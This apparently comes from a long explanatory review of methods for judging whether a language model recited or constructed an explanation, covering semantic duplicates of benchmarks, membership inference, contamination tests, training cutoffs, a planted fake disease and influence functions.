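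Training on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR helped the model as much on the other half as on the duplicated half, and as much as training on exact copies did. On MBPP, semantic duplicates helped with the other half more than exact copies did. On ZebraLogic, they hardly helped, and one kind of duplicate made the model worse. Training on passages that had similar vectors but were not duplicates produced no substantial gain on any of the three benchmarks, so being on the same subject isn't enough for a passage to help.

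Part of the MuSR gain came from the worked solutions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the fine-tuning examples. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead, accuracy rose to only 81–83%.

These experiments used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain. The researchers estimated from MBPP that a typical benchmark problem has about 4 semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. Part of Olmo 3's difference arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training. The four-in-10,000 rate is also an assumption for MuSR, which had no natural duplicates.

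Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalization* for the pattern they found, in which training on duplicates helps with new problems from the same benchmark but mostly not with related benchmarks. The evidence that it mostly doesn't help with related benchmarks is weak, as they partly acknowledge. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, which may have been too hard to show a gain, since Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing would give about 24%. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions and so isn't very similar to ZebraLogic. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was both similar to MBPP and within the model's ability, and the model's score on it rose by almost 12 points.

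### From problems to explanations

These results apply to explanations only by analogy. The definition of a duplicate relies on a program or puzzle having an answer that a computer can check, and there is no equally clear test of whether someone has explained why lakes freeze from the top. For MBPP, the judge also had instructions to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions. The same rule for explanations would count any page that discusses the question as a duplicate, even if the page gets the answer wrong.

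Still, a filter that misses a reworded programming exercise will very likely miss a reworded paragraph about ice. Training a model on many accounts of one phenomenon may also improve its explanations of similar phenomena, though nobody has shown this with the benchmarks above. Whether that would be recitation or generalization is a separate question.

A common explanation will have semantic duplicates in almost any large training text. A search for the lake explanation would therefore succeed whether the model recited its answer or constructed it, and the likelihood ratio of a match would be close to 1. A failed search would be much more informative, because a model can't recite an explanation that it never read. But the search would have to cover nearly all the training text. A 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing a page that occurs only once. The explanation would have to appear on about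 300 pages for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Research ideas in new words

Research proposals are more like explanations than programming exercises are, because they describe a method and argue that it should work. In 2024 and 2025, several groups reported that language models could write novel proposals. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 research documents written by language models. Earlier studies had instead asked experts to rate how novel such ideas were.

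The experts scored each document from 1 to 5 for similarity to earlier work. A 5 meant the method matched a published one step by step. The researchers then asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm the match. They classed 24% of the documents as plagiarized based on confirmed matches, or 36% counting unverified claims. In one case study, the model had reworded an existing method.

Automated plagiarism detectors often missed such cases, and the main difficulty was finding the earlier paper. Embedding search has the same weakness, since a source that the first stage fails to retrieve never reaches the judge in the second stage.

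A reviewer objected that Gupta and Pruthi's study had no control group, and they responded by adding human-written papers. The objection is important because experts looking for overlap will probably find some in human work too. The team behind the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system, similarly replied that many of the overlaps were citation omissions of a kind common among human authors.

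The 24% is good evidence that models often present existing ideas as new, but weaker evidence that they recited those ideas. The experts compared the documents with published papers, not with the models' training text, and two researchers in a crowded field can easily arrive at the same method independently. A step-by-step match makes coincidence less likely, especially if the steps include arbitrary choices that another researcher would probably have made differently.

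### Solutions that nobody remembered

Even specialists can overlook a source. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the site now lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" one of the problems by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described these as "previously unsolved" problems in a post he later deleted. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his website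 only meant that he didn't know of a solution.

Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That is different from reciting training text. Bubeck had praised GPT-5's literature search, so the model may well have read the papers online while working on the question.

The episode also shows that experts not knowing of a source can be weak evidence that none exists. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to choose the most sensible version. A paper may therefore solve a problem but state it quite differently from the website. An embedding search could help find the paper, but a judge might need a proof just to establish that the two statements are equivalent.

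AI systems have since produced solutions that are harder to trace to a source. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solved Erdős problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the anatomy of integers and the theory of Markov processes. If he is right, the model cannot have taken the whole solution from an earlier paper, though it may have learned many of the pieces from several papers.

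Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* from 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A correct answer is strong evidence against recitation, unless the problem had already been solved in an old paper that was overlooked, as has happened before.

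### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a repeating pattern of DNA nearby. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 AI agents (copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks themselves) searched genetic data for 21 hours, and that one of them noticed the pattern.

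Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes messages and other records that appear to confirm that Claude was extensively involved in his research. Mestre worries that Anthropic used his material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

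According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and says Claude's contribution was to connect it with the repeating pattern. Mestre says his group had made that connection more than a year earlier. Both sides agree the enzyme was already known, so the test for sameness has to compare the proposed connection.

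Mestre also found it striking that Claude had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment as his group. This is better evidence of copying if there were many suitable experiments to choose from. If this was the only one that recorded the relevant RNA, any competent researcher would have used it, and the overlap is hardly evidence of copying. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, because people in the field do similar work.

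There may also have been a more public source. In 2023 a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering these reverse transcriptases and others. Patent offices normally publish applications after about 18 months, so a model could have been trained on this one without access to anyone's conversations. But Anthropic says it knows of no published description of the whole system.

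Nobody has established that Mestre's work reached the agents. But the dispute raises the possibility that a user could tell a chatbot about an unpublished idea and the developer could later train a model on the conversation. A search of public web pages would miss this.

A model can also take an explanation from text it reads during the conversation. If a user uploads a draft that explains the enzyme and then asks Claude to explain it, Claude can restate the draft's explanation. Similarly, a question about lakes might supply part of the answer by mentioning that water is densest at 4°C. A search of the training text might find no match for such an answer, which would make it look constructed. The search therefore also needs to cover the user's messages, any uploaded files and any web pages the model opened.

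For the enzyme, that record would include the instructions Anthropic's scientists gave the agents. The Irish Times notes that the scientists supplied five example enzymes but did not publish their exact prompts. Checking the other route would require searching Claude's training text for the content of Mestre's drafts, which only Anthropic can do.

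## Testing for prior exposure when the training text is closed

People who cannot search a model's training text can still look in the model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on a particular passage. A model usually assigns a higher probability to a passage it was trained on than to a new one, and it can sometimes complete such a passage from its opening words. Tests based on these signs look for *exposure*, which means only that the passage was in the training text, and a model that was trained on an explanation may still have constructed its own.

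### How surprising the model finds a text

*Membership inference* means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given passage was in its training text. A program gets the probability the model assigns to each token in the passage, given the tokens before it, and turns these probabilities into a score. The tester counts the passage as seen if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that uses only the least probable tokens. They reasoned that a new text will usually contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text it has trained on is less likely to. Their score is

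Min-K% Prob(*x*) = (1 / *E*) × Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where the sum covers the *K*% of tokens in the text *x* with the lowest probabilities, and *E* is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set *K* to 20.

The phrase "over the lake like a quilt over a sleeping pike" has ten tokens if each word counts as one, and the score is the average log probability of the two least probable. If a model that wasn't trained on the phrase gives "sleeping" a probability of 0.01 and "pike" 0.001, the natural logarithms are −4.6 and −6.9, so the score is about −5.8. If a model that was trained on it gives its two least probable words 0.1 and 0.2, the score is about −2.0. A threshold of −4 would separate the two models. But a stock phrase such as "lakes freeze from the top down" could score well above −4 in a model that wasn't trained on it, because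 every word is easy to predict.

The direction of a Min-K% score is easy to get wrong. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used Min-K% to support the claim that its test data were largely new to the models, but its stated rule treats a high score as a sign that a passage is *not* in the training text. This may be only a slip in the write-up, since some papers define the score with a minus sign. If the researchers applied the rule as printed, their result would support the opposite conclusion.

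Shi and colleagues evaluated their score, Min-K%, on 394 old Wikipedia pages about events, which were probably in the models' training data, and 394 pages about events from 2023 onwards, which could not have been. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72.

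### Seen articles, or just old ones

That comparison has a serious weakness, because the seen pages were also older than the unseen ones. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed this age difference in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by using the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. Part of the Pile is a test set, taken from the same sources but kept out of training, so they could compare seen and unseen texts of the same kind and period.

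They tried five scores. *Loss* is the average improbability of the tokens. *Reference* subtracts a second model's loss to correct for text that any model would predict easily, and *zlib* makes the same correction with an ordinary file-compression program. *Neighbourhood* compares the text with slightly altered copies of itself, and the fifth is Min-K%. None of them reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code.

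The researchers then replaced the unseen Wikipedia articles with articles created in August 2023 or later. The table gives the AUC for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

| Score | Unseen articles from the same period | Unseen articles from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |
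| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

The model had not changed, so the scores must have risen because the newer articles were different. They mention people and events that did not exist when the developers collected the Pile, and far fewer of their seven-word strings occur in it. Min-K% can reach about 0.72 just by telling old articles from new ones. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier study's exact set-up, so they do not claim that age explains all of its result.

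In the earlier study, Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the Wikipedia pages, and Min-K% worked almost as well as before. For one model with 20 billion parameters, its AUC fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. Rewording breaks up the strings that the model trained on but doesn't change whether a page is about an event in 2023, so this result also suggests that Min-K% was at least partly detecting the date of the events rather than text the model had seen.

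Seen and unseen examples can also differ in ways other than age. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined eight published sets of such examples, including text and images. Simple classifiers that never consulted a model separated the two groups better than the published tests did. High scores on those sets are therefore not evidence that a test can detect training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about Min-K% and proposed testing whole datasets instead of single passages.

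More powerful tests have not done much better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used LiRA, which compares the model with many reference models that the tester has to train. On models that had gone through a training text of typical size once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Nobody outside a large laboratory could afford to train such reference models for a leading chatbot. Researchers continue to propose scores that need less computation, such as the one in *Gap-K%* (2026), which measures how far each token falls short of the model's top prediction. But *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) still describes the problem as hard, because a single text leaves little trace in a huge training text and many unseen texts overlap with seen ones.

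An AUC can be converted into a likelihood ratio for exposure if we assume that the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts, a test with an AUC of 0.7 flags about 18.3% of seen texts, so a flag is about 3.7 times as likely for a seen text as for an unseen one. At 0.517, the AUC of Min-K% on articles from the same period, the ratio is only about 1.1.

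Membership inference is particularly unreliable for common explanations. It works better when a model has trained on the same text repeatedly, but a model has probably trained on the lake explanation thousands of times, mostly in different words. Duan and colleagues tested the effect of small wording changes by replacing 5% of the tokens in seen texts with tokens of similar meaning. At a threshold that classified 10% of unseen texts as seen, the two scores they tried classified only 2.3% to 8.2% of the edited texts as seen. The edited texts therefore looked *less* familiar than texts the model had never trained on. We can infer very little from a result of "unseen" about whether the model has trained on the same explanation in other words.

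### Finishing a passage from its opening

Many commercial chatbots do not provide token probabilities, so a tester can instead give the model the opening of a passage, ask it to continue, and measure how closely the continuation matches the original. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, describe two early versions of this test. Sainz and colleagues asked models to write out benchmark items word for word. Golchin and Surdeanu gave models the openings of benchmark items and had GPT-4 judge how closely the completions matched the originals. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) replaces the judge with a count of shared n-grams.

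A stock phrase is weak evidence here, as it is in a search for exact matches, so the tester needs a passage with an unusual continuation that can't be guessed from the opening. If a model continues "The ice lies over the lake like a quilt over" with "a sleeping pike", it was very probably trained on that sentence or a quotation of it.

A model's failure to reproduce a passage is much weaker evidence about prior exposure than success is. Oren and colleagues report that existing memorization tests begin to work only when a passage appears about 10 to 30 times in the training text. A model may also have learned the content of a page without its wording, or its developers may have trained it not to reproduce long passages.

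### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues devised a test, with a known error rate, for whether a model was trained on a particular list, such as the questions in a benchmark. Suppose a physics teacher shuffles 1,000 questions and posts them online in that order. Because the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the list would favor it over other orders only by chance. If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones, it has probably trained on the list. Skill at physics would not explain the difference, because the order does not depend on physics.

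In the simplest version, the program takes the list, computes its probability in the published order and in many shuffled orders, and returns

*p* = (number of shuffled orders that are more probable than the published one + 1) / (number of shuffled orders + 1).

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 shuffled orders, *p* is 1/100. A model that had not seen the list would produce a result this extreme only about 1% of the time. To reach much smaller values without millions of shuffles, the researchers divide the list into about 50 blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

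They tried the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained mostly on Wikipedia, with ten benchmark test sets planted in the training text. The method missed the test sets planted only once, detected some at two copies, and became fairly reliable at about four. With ten copies or more, *p* was never higher than about 2 in 100 billion.

The test showed little sign that LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and two older models had been exposed to eight well-known benchmarks. The clearest exception was a *p* of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of easy science questions, which the researchers treat as borderline because they ran so many tests. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the method on multilingual benchmarks and found significant *p*-values for every model it tested except the basic version of Gemma.

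The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the datasets that *MEGAVERSE* flagged, contains several questions about each paragraph. If a dataset lists such questions together, a model may prefer the published order simply because neighbouring questions are about the same thing. Oren and colleagues checked for this problem by running their test on BioMedLM, which could not have seen the benchmarks because it was trained only on biomedical papers.

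Statistically, this is the best of the indirect tests, but it is of limited use for explanations. It can show that a model was trained on a list of science questions, perhaps with their answers, but not which answers the model memorized. It also cannot be used on a single paragraph about ice.

### Before and after the cutoff

Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its developers collected no more text. A tester can compare the model's accuracy on problems published before and after that date. A sharp drop on the newer problems suggests that the model did well on the older ones partly because it had trained on them or their solutions.

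The best-known example is from March 2023, when the engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. It solved 10 out of 10 older problems and 0 out of 10 newer ones. If age had made no difference, the chance that the ten problems it solved would all be the older ones was 1 in 184,756, so luck is not a reasonable explanation. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the comparison still illustrates the method well.

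GPT-4 may have stored complete solutions, or it may have learned from years of online discussion how to approach those particular problems. The result doesn't distinguish between the two. Newer problems may also be harder or use different techniques, a weakness that undermined many evaluations of membership inference. One way to check for this is to test a second model with a later cutoff. If its accuracy drops at its own cutoff instead of the first model's, a change in the problems is unlikely to be the cause.

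Content dated after the cutoff isn't necessarily new, either. Suppose a newspaper explains why a local reservoir froze last winter. The article may be newer than the model, but people knew the explanation before computers existed. A training text may also contain an answer long before the question appears on a benchmark, as with the Erdős problems that somebody had already solved. To use a cutoff as evidence that a model constructed an explanation, a tester has to argue that the explanation was unavailable before the cutoff, which is much harder than checking a date.

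### Questions that nobody has published

A tester can write new questions and keep them private. The model then cannot have trained on the questions themselves, whatever its cutoff, so the tester doesn't need a statistical test of exposure. The tester still has to check that the questions are new in substance.

It can be difficult to make sure that a new question has no published equivalent. Someone might think up the question "Why would pumping bubbles from the bottom of a lake keep part of it free of ice?" and find no page that asks it in those words. But marinas have used this method for decades to protect boats and docks, and companies that sell the equipment explain on their websites that the bubbles carry warmer deep water up to the surface. A specialist would probably spot this at once, so it helps to have specialists look for older equivalents before anyone uses the question.

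A private question also stops being private once someone puts it to a commercial chatbot, because the developer receives it and might later train on it. This was the worry in the enzyme dispute. The first test is therefore the least likely to be affected by earlier exposure. Later tests need new questions, a model that runs on the tester's own computer, or an agreement that the developer will not keep or use the conversations.

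If a model correctly answers a question that is new in both wording and substance, that is good evidence that it did not recite a complete explanation. It may still have filled in a learned outline or combined explanations from several pages, since the parts of an answer are usually public even when the whole answer is unpublished.

### A planted disease

The opposite approach is to publish something that exists nowhere else and see whether it turns up in a model's answers. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, did this with "bixonimania", an invented condition in which blue light from screens causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about it. The listed lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists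 Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, and at least one of the papers stated, "This entire paper is made up."

Chatbots still repeated claims about bixonimania. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said excessive exposure to blue light causes it. Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the condition, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

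Copilot's answer about bixonimania more likely came from live search than from training. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, dates the answer to 13 April 2024, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April. If both dates are right, Copilot cannot have taken its answer from either preprint, though it could have found the blog posts. Developers normally need months to train and release a model, while Copilot could search the web as it answered. Later models could have learned about bixonimania in training, and by then they had more to learn from, because a journal article had cited one of the preprints (the journal later retracted the article).

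Osmanovic Thunström mentions both routes in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She says that she designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training, but that chatbots now also take in information from the internet in real time. In a typical conversation, she says, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

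In such a conversation, the user has supplied most of the explanation. Models can produce explanations of things that do not exist, and a chatbot could connect screens, blue light and sore eyes without having read about bixonimania. But it could hardly have invented the name, so the name is strong evidence that the planted text reached the chatbot somehow. The rest of the explanation is much weaker evidence.

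A tester who wanted to separate the possible routes would need to record the date of planting and put the same neutral question to several models:

| Which models give the planted details | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Even a model trained before the planting, with web search off | Hints in the question, or a guess |
| With search off, only models trained after the planting | Training |
| Only models with search on | Pages found during the conversation |

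In an even better experiment, researchers would invent twenty diseases, publish ten chosen at random, and keep the other ten private. If a model then answered questions about the published ten more accurately, the random choice would rule out age and topic as explanations. Many membership inference tests looked better than they were because they didn't rule out such differences.

### From exposure to recitation

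When an explanation is as common as the one about the frozen lake, even perfect proof that the model had seen it would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, as would finding it in the training text.

Exposure is more informative when the explanation is rare. Suppose that only one page gives it, and that half of the models able to construct it have also read that page. A model that recites the explanation must have read it. The ratio for construction over recitation is then 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, so learning that a model has read the page doubles the odds that it recited the explanation rather than constructed it. Existing tests cannot prove that a model hasn't read the page, because they work best on text that was copied word for word many times, and a rare explanation probably wasn't.

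A model may also get little help from a correct answer that appears only once in its training text. Oren and colleagues cite Magar and Schwartz, who found that including one copy of a benchmark in the training text barely changed a model's score on it.

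## Tracing an explanation to training documents by their influence

A document can be in a model's training text without affecting what the model writes. The ideal check would be to train the same model twice, with and without the document, and compare the outputs. If both versions explain equally well why lakes freeze from the top, the model didn't need that document. But this takes a new training run for every document, so researchers usually estimate the result instead, using methods collectively called *training-data attribution*.

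### Training with and without a document

One pair of training runs isn't enough, even for small models. Two models with the same training text still differ, because training involves random choices such as the order of the documents, and these differences can hide the effect of a single page. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore trained many models on random parts of a collection and compared averages. Their measure is

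counterfactual memorization of *x* = average of *M*(*x*) over models trained with *x* − average of *M*(*x*) over models trained without *x*,

where *x* is a document and *M*(*x*) is the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them.

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trained 400 models, each with 112 million parameters, for each of three document collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents from its collection. About 100 models therefore saw any given document and about 300 did not, so comparing these two groups gave a score for every document using the same 400 models.

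If models trained on the page about the quilt and the pike predict 70% of its tokens correctly, and models not trained on it predict 45%, the page's score is 0.25. In a collection of news articles, reports of specific events often had intermediate or high scores. Stock-market notices written from a template scored only about 0.04, because models not trained on one notice had been trained on others almost like it. Among documents with at least one near-duplicate, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39).

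Thousands of pages explain why lakes freeze from the top, so removing one would change the model very little, and each page would score close to zero even if the model recited the explanation. A low score is therefore not evidence that the model constructed the explanation. The experiment would have to remove every page that gives the explanation, including pages that word it differently, and finding them all would take a thorough search.

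The same 400 models can also show how a document *x* affects a different text *x*′, such as a model's explanation. The formula is the same, except that *M*(*x*′) replaces *M*(*x*). Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual influence. The strongest influence they found was between near copies, such as the same news agency report on two websites. They suspect that in larger models a document could also strongly influence a text with the same meaning in different words, but they did not test this.

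### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training 400 copies of a leading chatbot is too expensive for anyone, but *influence functions* need only one trained model. They estimate how the model would change if a document counted very slightly more in training, rather than if it were removed. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

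Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and *L*(*z*, θ) for the loss on a training document *z*, which is higher the less probable the model finds the document. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. The formula then follows in four steps:

1. At the lowest point, the average loss has a slope of zero in every direction. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one per parameter, so ∇*L*(*z*, θ) shows how the loss on *z* changes as each parameter increases.
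2. Give *z* a small extra weight ε. This adds a slope of ε∇*L*(*z*, θ), so the old θ is no longer the lowest point. The parameters have to shift by some amount Δθ to reach the new one.
3. For a small shift, the slope of the average loss changes by about *H*Δθ. *H* is the Hessian, a table that records how each slope changes as each parameter changes. At the new lowest point the slopes must cancel, so *H*Δθ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0. Solving for the shift gives Δθ = −ε*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*, θ), where *H*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of *H* and plays the part of dividing by it.
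4. Let *f*(θ) be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the model's lake explanation. It changes by about ∇*f*(θ)<sup>T</sup>Δθ, which means multiplying each parameter's shift by the slope of *f* for that parameter and adding up the results. Dividing by ε gives the effect per unit of extra weight:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and increasing it lowers the loss on a page about ponds (∇*L* = −4) and makes the lake explanation more probable (∇*f* = 3). If *H* = 2, the influence is −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. Giving the page an extra weight of 0.01 would then raise the explanation's log-probability by about 0.06, making it about 6% more probable. If *H* were 0.5, the influence would be 24, because the parameter moves further on a flatter loss before the effect of the other documents offsets the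 change.

In a large model, *H* is far too big to compute. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, or roughly 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss. Training seldom does, and when it doesn't, *H* may have no usable inverse.

Barez and colleagues describe the usual solutions. Researchers replace *H* with a similar matrix and add a small constant along its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. A method called K-FAC then leaves out interactions between the network's layers and approximates each layer's part of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million. EK-FAC is a more accurate version of K-FAC.

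### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Computing influence over all the pretraining text would have required about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens. For each question, they ranked all the sampled passages by their influence on the model's whole answer, including its reasoning steps.

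Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 reasoning questions. For the smaller model, the reasoning questions were 20 arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 problems on finding the slope of a line through two points. The larger model got the same slope problems and 20 equations to solve, such as 5*x* + 21 = 91.

| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
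|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the 500 most influential passages, smaller model | 55% of questions | Twice |
| Answer found in the 500 most influential passages, larger model | 30% of questions | Never |
| Do the same passages influence different questions? | Mostly not | Often, if the questions need the same procedure |
| Influence of the passages, relative to the information in the answer | Usually higher, and more variable | Usually lower, and less variable |
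| Main sources of influential passages | Wikipedia, trivia | Mathematics, code, scientific papers, question-and-answer sites |

The researchers checked whether questions shared influential passages by calculating the correlation between the two lists of 5 million scores for every pair of questions. When two questions needed the same procedure with different numbers, passages that helped with one tended to help with the other. This pattern was clear in three of the four combinations of model and task, and strongest for the larger model on slope problems.

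A set of control questions resembled the reasoning questions but already contained the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" These mostly showed no such correlation, so a similar subject and style can't explain the whole result. Some of the correlation did seem to come from how the models laid out their steps.

The influential passages for the slope problems often showed how to do the calculation. One was a short computer program that finds the equation of a line through any two points. The top 100 passages included a method for calculating slopes for 16 of the 20 problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models used procedures learned from many documents and did not retrieve stored answers.

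The missing answers support this conclusion less than they first appear to, because they are informative only if the sample contained answers the models could have used. The sample did contain them for the sums, where a search found answers to individual steps outside the top 500 passages for 13 of the 20 questions. For the slope problems and equations together, the search found only three such steps. Very few pages work out the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), so the models could hardly have recited that answer. The correlations and the worked methods are better evidence because they show what the models may have used instead.

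In the larger model, the top passages accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a model simply retrieved facts from a few pages and learned procedures from many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, though they also say that noise could explain the result.

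The sample could also have missed rare but very influential pages. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because a model would hardly depend on rare pages for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers. They did not examine the fine-tuning data, which might also contain worked answers to similar problems.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a simple statistical model that recognizes handwritten digits. They removed training examples, retrained the model, and found that the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones.

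Influence estimates are less reliable for neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and colleagues found that the estimates often didn't match the results of retraining well. They were much better at predicting how an already trained network would change if it were adjusted to give one document more weight, while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues found that a document's influence fades as training continues, which limits how well the formula can predict the effect of retraining. The researchers could still correct a model's mistakes with a few more training steps on the influential examples.

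So a high score suggests that giving a page slightly more weight in training would make the finished model more likely to produce the lake explanation. It does not show that the model would have failed to explain the lake without that page, which the ideal experiment would test.

Ruis and colleagues ran their own retraining tests, but only on fine-tuning. In one, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions. When they removed the 2,000 questions with the most influence and fine-tuned again, average accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. Accuracy was 43% when they chose the questions with TracIn, a simpler method that compares the slopes directly, without *H*. Both methods found examples that mattered, and the one using *H* did somewhat better but took much more computation. The researchers say a similar test on pretraining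 text would take an extremely large amount of computation.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, got much worse results. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then used three influence methods to identify which example had most influenced a harmful answer. The methods picked a harmful example at least 92% of the time when half the examples were harmful, but only 0.1% to 7.3% of the time when 20 out of 250 were. A simpler method, choosing the example whose internal representation in the model was most similar to the answer's, succeeded about 98% of the time.

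This test favours similarity, because it assumes that the most influential example is of the same kind as the answer. The researchers also did not use EK-FAC. But the influence methods chose some harmless examples that are hard to defend as the main cause, such as one about recycling paper for an answer about insider trading. One reason the researchers give for such choices is that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

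Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, came closer to the ideal experiment for pretraining. They trained small models from scratch on text that contained particular facts or grammatical patterns, and again on the same text without them. To remove a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they tried to delete every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. When only the model trained on the full text got a fact right, they checked whether influence methods ranked the deleted sentences highly.

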